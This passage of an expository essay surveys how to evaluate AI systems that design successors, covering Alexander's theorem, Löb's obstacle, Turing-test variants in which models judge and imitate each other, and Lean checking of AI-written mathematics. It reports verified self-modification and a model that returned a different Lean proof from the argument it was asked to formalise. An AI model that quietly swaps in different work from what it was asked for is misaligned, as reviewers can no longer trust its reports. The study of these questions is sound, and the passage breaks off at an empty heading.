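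## What a designer can know about the system it builds

The Darwin Gödel Machine judges each new agent by running it on coding tasks. A designer that can reason about code might seek a stronger guarantee than a test score, such as knowing that its product will never reach a false conclusion. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) proves a limit on such knowledge for idealised intelligent machines that know mathematical facts. If one machine writes another and knows both the new machine's code and that the new machine is always right, the new machine must score lower than its maker on a particular measure of intelligence.

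### Programs that print programs

Alexander wanted a simple mathematical object that captures the ability to write intelligent machines. "A program that prints programs" describes only the ability to write programs. "A program that prints programs that print programs" adds one level, but an intelligent machine should be able to write machines that can also write intelligent machines. No finite number of levels captures that, so he needed a class of programs that print members of the same class.

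Alexander defines the *Intuitive Ordinal Notations* as the smallest set of programs such that a program belongs exactly when all its outputs belong. The definition is not circular, because the set can be built from the bottom up. A program that stops without printing anything belongs because it has no outputs outside the set. Next come the programs that print only programs already in the set, and so on without limit. The word "smallest" excludes a program that prints only a copy of itself, because it could enter the set only if it were already there.

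Ordinals number the levels of this class. They continue the counting numbers beyond the finite ones. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω (omega), the smallest ordinal greater than every finite number, and then ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω · 2. A notation's ordinal is the smallest one greater than the ordinals of all the programs it prints:

| Notation | Code | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
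| P0 | End | Nothing | 0 |
| P1 | Print('End') | P0 | 1 |
| P2 | Print('Print('End')') | P1 | 2 |
| Pω | A loop that starts with P0 and keeps wrapping the latest program in another Print command | P0, P1, P2 and so on forever | ω |
| Pω+1 | Print(Pω) | Pω | ω + 1 |

A similar loop that starts with Pω has the ordinal ω · 2, and one that starts with that program has ω · 3. Someone who notices this pattern can write a program with the ordinal ω² that prints all these loops. In an earlier paper, *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander suggests that each such leap takes pattern-matching, creativity and generalisation, and he conjectures that each takes more intelligence than the last.

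Alexander uses the programs in the table, which are not intelligent themselves, to measure machines that can recognise them. A machine "knows" whatever it would list if told to spend eternity listing the facts it knows, and it is "truthful" if all those facts are true. Its score is the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinal of every notation it knows to be a notation. For example, a machine that recognises P0, P1, P2 and every other finite level, but not Pω, scores ω.

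No machine can reach the top of this scale. If a program printed every notation and nothing else, it would itself be a notation, so it would have to print itself. Its ordinal would then have to be greater than itself, which is impossible. The scale therefore avoids a weakness of IQ tests, which is that a specialised program can master them.

### Why the designer scores higher

Suppose a truthful designer X writes a truthful product Y, and X knows both Y's code and Y's truthfulness. Alexander's proof that X scores higher has five steps:

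1. X considers what would happen if someone told Y to spend eternity listing the notations it knows. X knows Y's code, so X can write a program P that prints exactly that list.
2. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that every program on the list really is a notation.
3. Any program that prints only notations is a notation. X therefore knows that P is one.
4. P's ordinal is the smallest one greater than the ordinal of everything on Y's list. By definition, that is also Y's score.
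5. X's score is greater than the ordinal of every notation X knows. One of these is P, so X scores higher than Y.

If Y recognises every finite level but not Pω, then P prints all the finite levels and has the ordinal ω. X knows that P is a notation, so X scores at least ω + 1.

Running Y might be far too slow, but X never has to do it. X can write a general program that simulates any machine that lists notations, paste Y's code into it, and reason about the resulting program without running it.

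A truthful designer therefore cannot know both the code and the truthfulness of a truthful product that scores at least as high as the designer on this measure. The simplest case is a designer that prints a copy of itself. The copy has the same score, so a designer that knows its own code cannot know that the copy is truthful, and therefore cannot know that it is truthful itself. The logician William Reinhardt proved this limit on self-knowledge in 1985.

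The theorem still allows a designer to make a product that scores higher than the designer does. Suppose X copies its own code into Y and adds one premise, that everything X knows is true. The premise is correct, so Y is truthful too. Y knows X's code and knows that X is truthful, so the proof applies with the roles reversed, and Y scores higher than X. Y and every machine after it could make a successor in the same way. But X cannot know that Y is truthful, even though X wrote all of Y's code and Y's only new premise is about X.

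### Chains of designers

A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever. From ω, for instance, the first step down must land on a finite number. If that number is a billion, at most a billion more steps can follow. Suppose X1 writes X2, X2 writes X3 and so on, and each designer knows its product's code and knows that the product is truthful. Then the ordinal scores fall at each step, so the chain must end.

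Alexander compares this theorem to the Knight-Darwin law in biology, which states that no line of organisms can continue forever with a single parent in every generation. The comparison applies only loosely to real generations, because the theorem does not limit how long the chain can be. The first step down from ω could land on a billion or any larger finite number.

Making the design partly random would not prevent the decline. If X knows only that Y will be one of ten programs, but also knows that Y will be truthful, X must know that all ten are truthful, so each of them scores lower than X.

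Two designers can avoid the decline by working together. Each writes part of Y and keeps that part's code secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust Y, but neither knows all of its code. The theorem then does not apply, and Y may score higher than both. This might not work if one earlier machine created both designers. If that machine could infer Y's code and truthfulness from theirs, Y would have to score lower than that machine.

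Alexander speculates that researchers might therefore prioritise machines that collaborate, or limit the variety of machines if they want to keep AI under control. These suggestions seem premature, because keeping the code secret gives neither designer any new ability and only removes knowledge that the proof needs. The designers also need a reason to trust code they have never seen.

### What the theorem implies for real designers

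Alexander assumes that a machine knows every logical consequence of what it knows. By that standard, anyone who knows the rules of chess knows whether White can force a win. The score also ignores time, so a proof counts equally for a designer that would need a million years to find it and a product that finds it in an hour. Alexander accepts that a product may be faster and better at solving problems than its designer but still have a lower score. An evaluator who tested both for an afternoon could reasonably prefer the product.

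He also accepts that the score covers one kind of mathematical knowledge, and that a machine could be good at solving problems but poor at ordinals. Readers who object to calling this intelligence can use another name without affecting the theorem. But anyone evaluating designers needs to know whether the score tracks intelligence, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. In the example above, one extra premise made the successor score higher than its maker, which does not seem like a large gain in intelligence. The score also ignores where knowledge comes from. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, a machine can know that a very large ordinal exists because its mathematics professor said so. Chollet would attribute that result to the professor's help.

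For current AI, the theorem's most important assumption is that the designer knows its product is truthful. Developers who train a neural network have all its weights, the numbers that determine what it does, but no proof that its conclusions are true. Language models also make false statements, so they are not truthful in Alexander's sense. The theorem therefore does not apply to them, and it places no limit on what GPT-4 or the Darwin Gödel Machine can design.

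Alexander tries to close this gap in the earlier paper. He argues that a designer who wants a highly intelligent product will design it not to believe falsehoods, and so will know that it is truthful. But a designer can want a product to be free of errors without knowing that it is. Alexander also claims that his result "seems to disprove, or at least severely limit, the possibility of intelligence explosion". That is too strong, because Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not require any machine to prove that its successor is always right. Alexander's more cautious statement in the same paper, that an explosion is not a foregone conclusion, is easier to defend.

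A product can also learn after its designer has finished it. Alexander replies that at any moment the product will have made only finitely many observations, and someone could tell the designer what they were. The theorem would then compare the product with a better-informed designer, leaving open whether the product had surpassed the designer as it was when it finished the product. Ashby had this last comparison in mind when he argued that machines can exceed their makers by learning from experience.

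### Trusting a successor

A designer that lets its product make decisions needs to judge what the product will do as well as what it knows. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises work on this problem by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who call it *Vingean reflection* after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. A designer cannot predict every action of a more intelligent successor, because a designer that could would already be as intelligent. It therefore has to approve the successor on more general grounds.

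People rely on thoughts they cannot predict whenever they decide to think for longer. *Vingean reflection*, an introduction to the subject, gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to spend another minute on a move. The player cannot know in advance what thoughts that minute will bring, but expects them to be aimed at winning. Similarly, Alexander's designer approves Y without predicting which notations it will list, relying on the knowledge that all of them will be genuine.

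Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a version of the problem in their 2013 paper "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle". They imagined a series of agents, each of which builds the next only after proving that doing so will achieve a goal. "Tiling" refers to a property that repeats from one agent to the next, like a pattern of tiles.

The Löbian obstacle comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that is strong enough to describe its own proofs. Löb showed that T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only for statements S that it can also prove. So if T is consistent, it cannot prove that every statement it proves is true.

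The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then S." Assume that T proves "if T proves S, then S". Then:

1. If T proves L, it can also prove that it does so, because it can describe its own proofs. Together, L and "T proves L" give S, so T proves S.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1. It therefore proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
3. Combining this with the assumption, T proves "if T proves L, then S".
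4. That sentence is L, so T proves L.
5. By step 1, T proves S.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove in T that the action will achieve its goal, and it is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. It doesn't know which action the successor will choose, only that the successor will have a proof in T that the action achieves the goal. To approve the successor, the agent needs to know that such a proof would be correct for any action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T can establish this only for actions that T already proves will achieve the goal. The agent would have to check every possible action separately, which it was trying to avoid.

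*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why trusting an agent one has designed is harder than trusting a single piece of advice. The designer has to affirm that every judgement the new agent might ever make is correct.

A designer with a stronger formal system can approve a successor with a weaker one. If the designer's axioms include those of a formal system T and the statement that everything T proves is true, it can trust a successor that reasons only in T. But that successor would need a still weaker system for the agent it builds, so each agent in the chain can prove less than the one before, much as the scores decline in Alexander's theorem.

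### Ways round the obstacle

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about sentences that refer to themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid this. But Fallenstein and Soares consider it unlikely that real agents will rely on proof alone, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that AI's recent successes came after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning.

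Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, therefore study agents that reason with probabilities. They build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for such reasoning. In their account, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self if given the chance.

Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses in advance a plan for every situation it might face. They assume that a plan's value depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. For any plan in which the agent modifies itself, another plan produces the same behaviour without the modification, so the agent has no reason to prefer modifying itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that has already chosen all its later actions does not need to trust a later self that it cannot predict.

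The second theorem concerns an agent that chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but creates a coordination problem. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button on two occasions. On the second occasion it remembers the rules but not what it pressed before. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, it expects to earn more by pressing red. It could therefore end up with $5 when $10 was available, and would do better if it could modify itself to press green both times.

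To rule out such cases, the theorem assumes that any plan at least as good as the agent's own also looks at least as good when judged one action at a time. Demski and colleagues call this "bold and unjustifiable", because the agent ends up trusting itself based on an assumption that its decisions are good. They also explore weaker assumptions, but say that such theorems are still a long way from offering significant practical advice.

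A designer can also avoid the obstacle by giving its successor less freedom. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* discusses forbidding the successor to act, so that it only assists by proving theorems, or restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite.

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, develops a more flexible restriction. A system may change itself only if the change comes with evidence, such as a proof, that a small independent checker accepts. A language model can propose both the change and the proof, and nobody has to trust the model.

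In her example, the system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The expression (2 3 4) would normally cause an error, because 2 is not a function. One change makes the interpreter multiply the numbers, so that the expression gives 24. The checker accepts this change because the accompanying proof shows that it extends the interpreter without altering what the interpreter already did, so (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The checker rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists. The system can change the rules for accepting changes, but only through another checker one level up.

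This approach works because the designer has to prove only one stated property of each change, not that its successor will always be right. Someone still has to choose the property and trust the checker. The proof that the interpreter's existing programs still work also does not show whether the changed interpreter is better at anything that matters. To find that out, the designer has to test the changed interpreter or have another system examine it.

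## Using one intelligent system to judge another

An evaluator can avoid defining intelligence by leaving the decision to a judge. The philosopher Ned Block says in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that Turing's imitation game uses a judge in this way, so that nobody has to specify which behaviour shows intelligence. An evaluator could likewise ask an experienced engineer, or another AI system, to question a system that designs other systems and decide whether it is intelligent.

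The verdict depends on the judge, and Block notes that human judges may reject an intelligent machine because its style of thought seems mechanical, or accept a mindless one. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, looks for keywords and picks stock replies, yet its creator's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Asking judges how intelligent a machine is, instead of whether it is human, would not help. A definition of intelligence based on their answers would be circular, and they might still be prejudiced against mechanical styles.

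### Human judges and language models

In the standard version of the game, the judge questions the person and the machine at the same time. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this version with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from the research website Prolific, who took turns as judges and as human players. Each game lasted up to five minutes, and the median game had only eight messages.

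OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 each played with two sets of instructions. Both sets told the model to convince the judge that it was human. The longer set also described a character to play, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA took part as a check that judges could recognise a weak machine. A later study used 15-minute games and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human:

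| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with character | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with character | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without character | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 without character | 26% | 47% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

If judges cannot tell a machine from a person, the machine should win about half its games. Jones and Bergen conclude that all three models pass when they play the character. The weakest support for this is Llama's result with undergraduates. Llama won 49 of 108 games, so its true win rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 55 percent, and the judges may have had an advantage too small to detect in 108 games.

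Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 percent of its games overall, so it seemed more human to them than the real people did. It was not strictly indistinguishable from people, because anyone who reversed the judges' verdicts would have found the real person 73 percent of the time. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each player with their own idea of a person, which real people may not fit. They suggest that the human players might have done as well if they had played the same character.

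Judges made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They were especially accurate when they judged a player to be human for not knowing something. Answering every hard question correctly can therefore reveal that a player is a machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game tests humanlikeness rather than directly testing intelligence. This is a serious drawback for an evaluator of designers, because the game rewards a machine for hiding the abilities that the evaluator wants to see.

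### Block's table of conversations

*A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* describes the orthodox view that Turing's game defines intelligence. On this view, a machine is intelligent if and only if its behaviour in the game matches a person's. Block imagined a machine that would pass without being intelligent:

1. People can type only a limited number of letters in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite.
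2. A large team of programmers lists conversations in which one side always replies sensibly, covering everything the other side might type.
3. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line.
4. After each further remark, the machine looks for conversations that match everything so far.

Block's machine would reply sensibly to anything, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. A machine need not think as people do to be intelligent, but some ways of producing sensible replies do not count as intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks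 intelligence.

Nobody could build the full table of stored answers because, like the table of AIXI's moves, its size multiplies with every turn. An evaluator who sees a machine pass a long and varied test can therefore rule out a complete table. Block's argument refutes the definition of intelligence as passing the test, but passing may still be good evidence of intelligence. Stored answers are a more practical worry in short tests on familiar topics, where they can cover much of what a judge is likely to ask.

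The table is also a product, designed by its programmers, and someone who talked to it would learn a good deal about how clever they were. But Block does not think a machine's intelligence always belongs to its makers. If people build in general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence is the machine's own, just as a child's intelligence does not belong to its parents. An evaluator can apply this distinction by testing a product on problems its designer did not foresee. A product that fails on all of them may only be repeating its designer's work.

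### Making the machine the judge

In 1996, Watt proposed an inverted Turing test, in which the machine is the judge and passes if it recognises intelligence in others the way people do. *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* argues that people attribute minds to others through "naive psychology", an evolved ability to predict and understand behaviour, and that this biases the judge in Turing's original game.

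A system that recognises intelligence could use that ability to choose among its own drafts, so a test of that ability might seem well suited to designers. But a machine could pass without understanding anything, by asking a fixed list of questions, comparing the answers with stored statistics on how people usually answer, and accepting anyone who came close enough. To pass, it would also have to share people's mistakes, such as choosing ELIZA over a real person in almost a quarter of games. The test may also add little to Turing's, because a judge in the ordinary game can already show the machine a conversation and ask whether the speaker is human.

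### Recursive tests

People have two roles in Turing's game, as judges and as the thing imitated. In 2012, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in *Turing Machines and Recursive Turing Tests*, removed people from both. They describe any imitation game by four parts:

| Part | Turing's game | A version without people |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution, which supplies the subject to imitate | The human population | All programs, with simpler ones more likely |
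| Evaluee, which does the imitating | A machine | Any agent |
| Judge | A person | A rule that checks whether two answers are identical |
| Interaction | Typed conversation | Random strings of 0s and 1s, which both subjects answer |

Formally, the subject is a random Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer running a program. In each round, the subject and the evaluee receive the same string and reply to it, and then the evaluee sees the subject's reply. If the subject always reverses the string, for example, a good evaluee will notice after a few rounds and match every later reply. The score depends on the number of matches. The test therefore measures how well an agent learns a rule from examples, much like the letter-series test described earlier, and does not require an intelligent judge.

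But difficulty in this game does not always come from intelligence. A program that returns entries from a long list of arbitrary digits would be harder to imitate than many intelligent systems. Programs drawn at random are also very unlikely to be intelligent. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues address the second problem with the Darwin-Wallace distribution, named after the two discoverers of natural selection. In their imitation game it works like this:

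1. Draw a population of agents, with simple ones more likely.
2. Score each agent on how well it imitates subjects drawn from the same distribution.
3. Make the agents with higher scores more likely to appear in the next round.
4. Repeat the test with the new distribution.

Agents that do well in one round become the subjects that others must imitate in the next, so the test should grow harder without anyone deciding which agents are intelligent. Nobody can carry out the full procedure, because it includes quantities that no program can compute. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest approximating it with one-to-one games and ratings like those used in chess. They also warn that the ratings might not be consistent, since a low-ranked agent could be better at imitating a high-ranked one than the other way round.

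Repetition also strengthens whatever the first round rewards. People who improved thermometers could compare instruments that worked in different ways, but here the surviving agents supply the next test. If the game favours agents that are merely good at matching strings, more rounds will produce agents that are even better at it.

### The Generalized Turing Test

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, use one agent to judge another directly. An agent can be anything that exchanges messages. To test agent A against agent B:

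1. A fresh copy of B acts as the judge.
2. Chance decides whether the judge talks to another copy of B or to A, which has instructions to imitate B.
3. The judge asks whatever it likes, then says whether it has been talking to a B.

A passes against B if the judge is right with probability at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is a small allowance above guessing. This is written A ≥ B. If A passes against B but B does not pass against A, then A > B.

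Mitropolsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in the essay *What is Intelligence?* that the symbol might stand for "at least as intelligent as" because, if B cannot tell A from itself, A can do everything that B can do, at least from B's perspective. That qualification matters because a judge that always answers "yes" is right half the time, so every agent passes against it. If B were an excellent designer but judged this carelessly, the test would rank every agent as at least B's equal.

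### When the comparisons form a ranking

A ranking requires the comparisons to be transitive, which means that if A ≥ B and B ≥ C, then A ≥ C. This may seem obvious, since A can do whatever B does and B can imitate C. But A has only fooled B, and C might ask questions that B would never think of. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that A ≥ C if the following conditions hold:

- When B is the judge, it sometimes asks the other party to imitate C, then continues as if it were C judging. It does this with probability ζ (zeta). In its other games, it does at least as well as guessing.
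- When B imitates C as a judge, its behaviour differs from C's by no more than a small amount γ (gamma).
- A imitates C at least as well when someone asks it directly as when it is imitating B imitating C, except with a small probability δ (delta).

If A ≥ B with an allowance of α and B ≥ C with an allowance of β, then A ≥ C with an allowance of α/ζ + β + γ + δ, where ζ is the share of games in which B asks for an imitation of C. Suppose α is 0.01, β is 0.05, and γ and δ are both 0.02. If B asks for an imitation of C in one game out of ten, the allowance for A ≥ C is 0.19, so C could still be right up to 69 percent of the time. If B does so in one game out of 100, the allowance is more than 1, and the evaluator learns nothing from the result. Mitropolsky and colleagues do not claim that current models meet the conditions.

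### Imitating an unfamiliar agent

A capable agent might fail the test only because it has never encountered a B, so in the querying version A can talk to a "specimen" of B before the game. A has to stop when the game begins, because otherwise it could pass the judge's questions to the specimen and copy the answers. Block gives a similar example of a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

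An agent that passes the basic test should normally pass the querying version too, since it can ignore the specimen. The reverse is false. Suppose every copy of B stores the same password, and B asks for it when judging. An agent that does not know the password fails the basic test, however capable it is. In the querying version, it can ask the specimen for the password and then imitate B perfectly.

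Querying would not reveal every secret to A. If each copy of B could encrypt a number with the same hidden key, A could watch a specimen do this many times without learning the key. Mitropolsky and colleagues leave more sophisticated attacks of this sort to later work. Even with querying, therefore, a failure may show only that A lacks a secret.

### Nine models judge each other

Mitropolsky and colleagues then ran 2,160 games between nine language models available in April 2026. They used 80 games to estimate each result among three leading models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) and mostly 50 for other pairs. The fooling score is the average share of games in which other models accepted an imitator as one of their own. The judging score is the average share of correct verdicts.

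| Model | Fooling | Judging | Average | Rank on Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.727 | 0.810 | 0.769 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.721 | 0.772 | 0.747 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.907 | 0.550 | 0.729 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.708 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.745 | 0.568 | 0.656 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.565 | 0.578 | 0.571 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 0.495 | 0.448 | 0.471 | 7 |
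| Qwen3 32B | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.454 | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.380 | 0.510 | 0.445 | 9 |

The game ranks the models in nearly the same order as the Artificial Analysis index, which combines results on standard tests (the rank correlation is 0.97). Mitropolsky and colleagues call this their most surprising result, because their game has no fixed questions. But the sample mixes leading models with much smaller ones, which probably raises the agreement, as the mix of old and new models did in Epoch AI's comparison. The researchers caution that the agreement does not show that the game measures general intelligence.

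The average hides large differences between how well a model fools others and how well it judges them. GPT-5.4 was the best at fooling other models but only sixth at judging. It recognised other copies of itself in 7 of 39 games and rejected nearly all imitators. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 39 of 40 genuine copies of itself, but also all 40 of GPT-5.4's imitations.

The results for single pairs are also uncertain. A judge that gives 45 correct verdicts in 80 games is right 56 percent of the time, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 45 to 67 percent, so the judge may be guessing or may be right two times out of three. Ruling out guessing would take about 240 games at the same success rate. Showing that a judge's true rate is no higher than 55 percent would take about 385 games, even if exactly half its verdicts were correct. With ε set to zero, just under 60 percent of the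 chains from A to B to C in the experiment were transitive, and some of the exceptions may be due to chance.

### What the judges looked for

A judge can recognise its own kind by testing abilities or by noticing style. Mitropolsky and colleagues used software to sort the judges' messages in games with and without querying, and found messages of these kinds in 2,817 games. In 88.5 percent of these, the judge asked about identity or style, and in 62.6 percent it asked about subjects such as mathematics, logic, science or coding. Only 7.2 percent of all games contained questions about such subjects but none about identity or style.

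The researchers also changed the judges' instructions. Rewording them made a clear difference in only one of nine comparisons. Forbidding judges to use identity and style, and requiring a question that tested ability, had a much larger effect on Opus. The table shows how often Opus correctly rejected three imitators:

| Imitator | Original instructions | Style forbidden | Style forbidden, hard questions encouraged |
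|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 4% | 20% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96% | 28% | 60% |
| Ministral 8B | 100% | 96% | 96% |

Mitropolsky and colleagues conclude that surface style matters for some pairs but does not explain the overall pattern. Opus's results suggest that this judge relied heavily on style. When it could not use style, it accepted Qwen3 32B, one of the weakest models in the sample, in 18 of 25 games. Opus did better when encouraged to ask harder questions, so the two models did differ in ability, but it often failed to ask the questions that would have revealed the difference.

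Practice with a specimen made Gemini's imitation of Opus almost impossible to detect, but made some other imitations worse. In the transcripts the researchers inspected, imitators sometimes caricatured a few of the specimen's habits.

### What imitation shows about design

These experiments tested conversation. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, Harnad ranks tests by how much of a system must be indistinguishable from a human. The tests range from fragments of its abilities, through conversation, to physical behaviour and internal workings. A conversational test can miss design ability entirely. Neural architecture search could not take one because it cannot hold a conversation, and a fluent model might talk convincingly about software it could not build.

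An evaluator could adapt the Generalized Turing Test to design, because an agent's messages can contain code. The judge, B, would request programs for a range of jobs, run them, and decide whether they came from the agent being tested, A, or from another copy of B. If B is a good designer and cannot tell A's programs from its copy's, A has shown that it can do at least the design work that B thought to request and was able to check.

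The game would not reveal how far A's ability exceeds that floor. If A wrote a program that ran ten times as fast as anything B could write, B would notice, so A would have to submit a slower one. The evaluator could reverse the roles and see whether B can imitate A, but B might fail for reasons unrelated to design. In one of the conversational games, Opus was imitating Gemini when the judge asked for a haiku about its true identity, and Opus wrote one identifying itself as Claude. It lost because it revealed its identity, so the loss is not evidence about its ability to write software.

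Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that a good imitator could in theory act like any intelligent being after observing its behaviour, if efficiency did not matter. That would be a powerful ability to learn, but imitation requires something to imitate, and a designer also has to make things that nobody has made before.

An outside judge would avoid relying on B's opinion of itself, and it makes transitivity easier to prove. But whether the test finds any differences can depend on the judge. In a smaller experiment by Mitropolsky and colleagues, Opus gave four other models scores ranging from 0.29 to 0.77. With Gemini as the judge, all four scored between 0.48 and 0.52, because Gemini rejected almost every imitation.

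An evaluator could reduce the influence of a designer's style by removing comments from its programs, putting the code in a standard format and scoring it on held-out tasks. Most of the evidence would then come from the scores rather than the judge's impression. An intelligent judge would still be useful for choosing the next job after seeing how a designer handled the last one. Opus's success rate at judging Gemini's imitations of it rose from 40 percent with one question to 90 percent with three or more.

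## Judging a system more capable than the judge

A judge can often check work that it could not have done, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anyone can confirm by hand that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding those factors by dividing 8,051 by each prime in turn takes 23 divisions. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer.

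Many of a designer's products are easy to check in this way. A head teacher who could not write a timetabling program can still check that a timetable it produces never puts a teacher in two rooms at once. But the check covers only that timetable, and the program may fail at another school. Nor does the check show that the timetable is the best possible. Similarly, anyone with a computer can expand AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices and confirm that 48 multiplications are enough, but this does not show that 47 would be too few.

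### Interactive proofs

Some claims have no short answer that a judge could check. Computer scientists deal with many of these through *interactive proofs*, in which a weak verifier puts unpredictable questions to a strong prover. A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. The prover claims that they differ, but the verifier is colour-blind and cannot see it:

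1. The verifier shows the prover one ball in each hand.
2. The verifier hides both hands and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls.
3. The verifier shows the balls again and asks the prover whether they have changed places.
4. They repeat this many times.

If the balls differ, the prover is right every time. If they don't, the prover can only guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the verifier can therefore be almost certain of a difference they cannot see.

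In 1990, the computer scientist Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with limited computing time can use this method to check any yes-or-no answer that a computer could find with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the search took. One example is whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. The question has to be mathematically exact, so the method cannot establish that a program is what a customer needs.

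Stuart Shieber (2007) applied the idea to Block's table of stored conversations in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. Block's example rules out a logical proof that a machine is intelligent, so Shieber asks for a statistical one. Because the complete table is too large to build, a real machine could store only some conversations, and a judge's questions would soon go beyond them. A table that covered half the conversations a judge might start would pass 20 independent ones about once in a million tries, like the guessing prover. A machine that keeps passing almost certainly has a more general way of producing its replies.

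Shieber concludes that passing the Turing test is, for practical purposes, sufficient for intelligence. Block could still deny that every general method of producing sensible replies is intelligent. Shieber's argument also depends on judges asking unpredictable questions, but most judges in Jones and Bergen's experiment made small talk.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians are now checking results they did not find themselves. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Judging these proofs raises the same difficulty as judging a program that nobody fully understands, although proofs are not working systems.

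About 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's published collection of AI-written mathematics came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)). Someone writes a precise statement and its proof as code, and the software checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier results. If the proof has no gaps and no added axioms, the Lean statement is established, and a judge can accept it without following the argument. The judge still has to read the statement and its definitions, but these can be a small fraction of the whole, as Kallel and El Louadi argue about another set of AI-written results discussed in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026).

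Lean's check cannot show that a Lean statement means the same as the original in the manuscript. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes an AI system that translated 20 mathematical papers into Lean. All the translations passed the check, but four specialists found that 21 of the 494 statements did not match the papers. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) notes that a project can compile even if its central theorem relies on a placeholder for a missing proof.

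People also make mistakes when they translate theorems into formal language. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated 50 theorems by hand and reviewed the results. AI models then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11. In seven other cases, the models found that the original paper had left out an assumption the theorem needed to be true. So an AI system can help a weaker judge decide whether a statement is the right one, as long as people check its findings, as they did here.

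A Lean proof of a theorem does not show that the manuscript's argument for it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. When they asked for this argument in Lean, the model instead returned a correct proof that used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

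Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function using four extra derivatives, or rates of change. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch matters little to a judge who only wants to know whether the model solved the problem, but much more to a mathematician who wants to learn the method from the paper.

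Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program could resolve every ambiguity in every mathematical text. But the result concerns all possible texts, and specialists can still compare a particular paper with its translation.

### What reviewers have found

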